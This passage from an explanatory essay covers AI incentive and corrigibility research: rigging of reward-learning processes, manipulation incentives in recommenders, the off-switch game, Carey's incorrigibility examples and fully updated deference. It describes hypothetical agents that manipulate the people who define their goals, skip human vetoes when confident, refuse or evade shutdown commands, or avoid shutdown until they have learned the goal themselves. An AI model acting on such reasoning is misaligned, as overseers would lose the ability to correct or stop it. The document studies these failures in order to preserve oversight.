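The weaker condition is that the process is unriggable. Let *e*(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history *h*. The expected value of *e*(h) must then be the same whatever policy π the agent follows:

Σ_h P(h | π) · e(h) does not depend on π

This is the averaging property from the online exchange. The leading question violates that property when answers define the goal, because asking it raises the expected share of "flexible" goals from 0.7 to 0.95.

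The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the reply as final. Becoming a banker is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for becoming a doctor. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say.

If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines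 which career is right, so the answers can't both reflect a fixed fact.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and by default the agent earns its reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can change the rewards so that it earns the reward if it loses. Whether or not it makes this swap, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

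Riggable processes can lead to choices that are worse by every standard the agent might adopt. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes choices that are worse by every such standard. They also prove that, with a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same behaviour, though it may give the agent strange goals. For the child with two independent parents, the goal in a family where both say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

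The researchers then trained agents on a small grid. Money one step north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1. The father is closer than the mother, but the researchers took the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

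| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

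In the first case, the ordinary agent asks a question whose answer it can predict, though according to the reply in the online exchange it would have no reason to. In the second, it avoids asking because it can predict an unwelcome answer. Until it asks, its goal remains half banker and half doctor, so taking the money looks like a good compromise.

The counterfactual agent avoids both mistakes because its actions don't affect its goal. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to pursue whatever goal someone *will* write in an envelope in an hour. That agent could write the goal itself. It would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope if its goal were instead what the person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on.

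A designer could similarly define the right ticket as the one the traveller would choose in response to a neutral question. A leading question would then be worth little, because its answers are poor evidence of that choice. But the designer would have to specify what counts as neutral, and Armstrong and colleagues note that even "asking" and "parent" need definitions that a machine can use. They also warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to rule out influence must settle a great deal in advance.

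### Reasons to observe and reasons to control

Before building an agent, a designer can check whether it would have an incentive to influence people. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Each diagram has one node for the agent's decision *D*, one or more for its utility, and the rest for other relevant variables. An arrow from a variable into *D* means that the agent observes that variable before it decides.

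To test whether a variable *X* that the decision *D* doesn't affect could have value of information, the designer adds an arrow from *X* to *D*. The designer then checks whether *X* could still give the agent information about the utility that its decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. If the diagram rules this out, knowing *X* has no value, whatever numbers are used in the diagram. Otherwise, some set of numbers gives it a positive value. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades. The diagram shows that school quality affects grades and gender doesn't, so knowing which school an applicant attended can be valuable for the prediction, but knowing their gender can't.

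The test for control is different. An agent can have an incentive to control *X* only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to *X* and on to its utility:

D → … → X → … → U

A system that recommends posts to earn clicks illustrates the difference. It would benefit from knowing a user's original opinions, but it cannot change what those opinions were. It can change the user's later opinions, which affect clicks, so it may have an incentive to manipulate them. For example, it might recommend emotive content if emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the incentive to manipulate later opinions, provided the model really predicts what the user would click with those original preferences.

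In the ticket example, the node to check is the traveller's need. If the need is a fixed fact, it affects both the reply and the score, but no arrow runs into it from the assistant's question, so the assistant can benefit from learning the need but can't control it. If the designer instead defines the need as whatever the traveller replies, a chain runs from question to reply to need to score, and the assistant has a reason to steer the traveller.

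The diagram can't distinguish a clear question from a leading one, since both affect the reply. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Its accuracy depends on how well the designer knows what causes what. A designer who believes that questions never change people's needs will leave out the most important arrow, the one from questions to needs.

### The off-switch game

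Even an agent that never influences the answers may stop wanting them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out an action worth *U* to the human, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A human who knows *U* and chooses rationally allows the action only when *U* is at least 0. The robot's gain from waiting for the decision is therefore

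Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of information about whether the action is good or bad. It is never negative, because free information never has negative expected value, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. If the robot acts without permission, it scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, so it would do better to switch itself off and score 0. With a human veto, it averages 0.6, because the human stops every bad action. If the probability of a good action is 0.99, the robot averages 0.97 acting alone, and the veto raises that only to 0.99.

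| Probability that the action is good | Best score without the human | Value of a veto by someone who is always right | Value of a veto by someone who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

If waiting for the human's decision loses 0.05 points, a robot that puts the probability that its action is good at 0.99 will act without waiting, because the human's veto is worth only 0.02 points. That is the best choice if the 0.99 is right. If the true probability is 0.6, acting loses 0.2 points on average, while waiting would gain 0.55. A robot that follows this calculation skips human oversight for the actions it is surest about, including its most confident mistakes.

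The last column shows that deferring differs from asking for information, because an agent can ignore a bad answer but not a veto. At 0.99, an agent that heard "no" from someone who is wrong 10% of the time would still put the chance of a good action at 92%, so it would go ahead if it could. Giving that person the final say therefore lowers the agent's expected score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to nursery and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

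For a normally distributed belief about *U*, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is its slope. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random, like lightning. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's true value.

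Keeping the robot very uncertain, an obvious response, makes it propose worse actions because it ignores good evidence about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

Later work shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that small changes to three of them can remove the incentive to defer: that the game is played once, that the human is rational, and that feedback is free. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this type shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

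In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI can always defer to a rational human who sees everything, and never needs to defer if it sees everything. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or giving the AI less can make the AI less willing to defer.

### When the prior or the reward model is wrong

The off-switch result also assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about what the human might want. If it assigns zero probability to the action being harmful, it assigns no value to a veto, just as the ticket assistant assigned no value to asking about a cancelled trip that was missing from its list.

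*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which the reward model is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal name for an assistance game. In one example, the human knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake has reversed a sign, so the AI calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It then expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, both better than the safe action, and ignores any instruction not to take it.

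In 5% of cases, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50 points, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average result is negative whatever instructions the human gives. Carey tries several ways to fix the design.

| Change to the design | What the faulty AI does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown command that the AI may refuse | Refuses | Negative |
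| A shutdown command that the AI is built to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, but the AI can avoid the state where the command works | Avoids it | Negative |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a correctly programmed AI | 0 |
| A reward for shutting down that matches what it would lose, when avoiding the command has a small cost | Allows shutdown | Positive |
| The same reward, when avoiding the command brings a small gain | Avoids it | Negative |

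The last two rows test indifference, an older approach that tries to make an AI neutral about whether it is shut down. Whether the approach works here depends on a trivial gain or loss, such as the gain from using the button's parts for something else.

The error rate in Carey's example is arbitrary, so the 0.9 isn't a forecast. The stronger point is that an off switch is most useful when something else in the system has gone wrong, and an AI that defers because of its own beliefs may stop deferring just then. A check on those beliefs can fail too. One proposal has the AI obey people for a trial period and act for itself only if its model has predicted their instructions well. Carey imagines an AI that can't tell a good action from a bad one because its model treats them as the same. It predicts every instruction correctly, passes the trial and then always performs the bad action.

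### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty about the goal gives only temporary protection. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that people know which. It starts pursuing the first, then sees its programmers reach for the off switch. It concludes that the first goal is wrong and considers the other two equally likely.

Suppose two goals remain possible, and a compromise between them would score 4 whichever is right. If the AI shut down, people would pursue the right goal and score 6, so shutting down is better than compromising, even though people are less capable than the AI. But if the AI could find out which goal was right, it could score 10. Its best plan is to avoid being shut down, study people until it knows what they want, and then do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the same weakness in their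 model, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal.

Making the AI's uncertainty about the goal impossible to resolve doesn't solve the problem. The AI defers because it treats people's behaviour as evidence of the right goal, so it can also learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, the AI has no reason to expect them to do better than it would. It will average over the goals it can't tell apart and pursue that average as if it were the known goal.

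This doesn't matter if the AI has learned people's true goal, since it then needs no correction. But an AI that started from a bad prior may use all the available evidence and still settle on the wrong goal, with no remaining reason to listen. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. It has a reason to ask people about the colour, but their answers won't change its plan to make paperclips.

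### Ways to preserve oversight

Defenders of assistance games reply that this is a problem with the prior. If the prior includes people's true goal and the AI learns correctly, its eventual confidence is justified, and shutting it down would be a mistake by people's own standards. On this view, the remedy is a prior broad enough to include that goal.

This answers the objection in principle, but Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and every possible goal is computationally intractable. The AI also needs an accurate model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. If travellers habitually buy cheap tickets they later regret, and the assistant assumes every purchase reflects what they want, seeing more purchases will make it more confident in the wrong preference. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a deeper doubt. If some human values can't be compared on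 a single scale, there is no true utility function for a prior to include, however rich the prior is.

A designer can also limit how confident the agent may become. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people are not fully rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and raises the question of whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring. In the veto example, capping the agent's confidence at 0.95 makes the veto worth 0.10, so the agent accepts the 0.05 loss from waiting. Waiting loses a net 0.03 points when the true probability is 0.99 and gains a net 0.75 when it is 0.6. If those are the only two possibilities, the cap is worthwhile as long as more than about 4% of the agent's 0.99 estimates should be 0.6.

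With the cap, the agent still decides by comparing losses. If waiting loses 0.20 points, it also goes ahead at 0.95. Adding a penalty for each question to the agent's objective, as Jeon and Van Roy recommend, has the same limitation.

Oversight is more robust when it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. Carey suggests a small shutdown module that overrides everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove or evade the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. The fixed limits on access to private files are similar, because they apply however valuable the agent thinks a file is.

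*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference to people and other safety goals above the agent's ordinary task. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent considers its task only to break ties between options that do equally well on the safety goals, so no gain on the task can justify resisting a command. The paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. For example, an agent can obey every shutdown command but do harm until someone gives one. This approach also depends on correct specification, because a mistake in the definition of deference would take priority over everything else.

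In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and uses rewards to learn when asking is worthwhile. The AI can be willing to accept oversight without being uncertain about what people want. But that willingness depends on the rewards, so a designer who sets them badly can teach the AI not to ask.

Requiring an agent to ask every time would remove that choice, but it could make the requests less useful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a case in which the AI and the human each know something the other doesn't. If the AI asks only when its information suggests a problem, the request serves as a warning. If it asks every time, the human can't tell the risky proposals from the safe ones. The human then either lets them all go ahead, so asking adds a burden without correcting anything, or shuts down good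 proposals along with bad ones. A shutdown command that always works doesn't have this drawback, because people can use it without waiting for the agent to ask.
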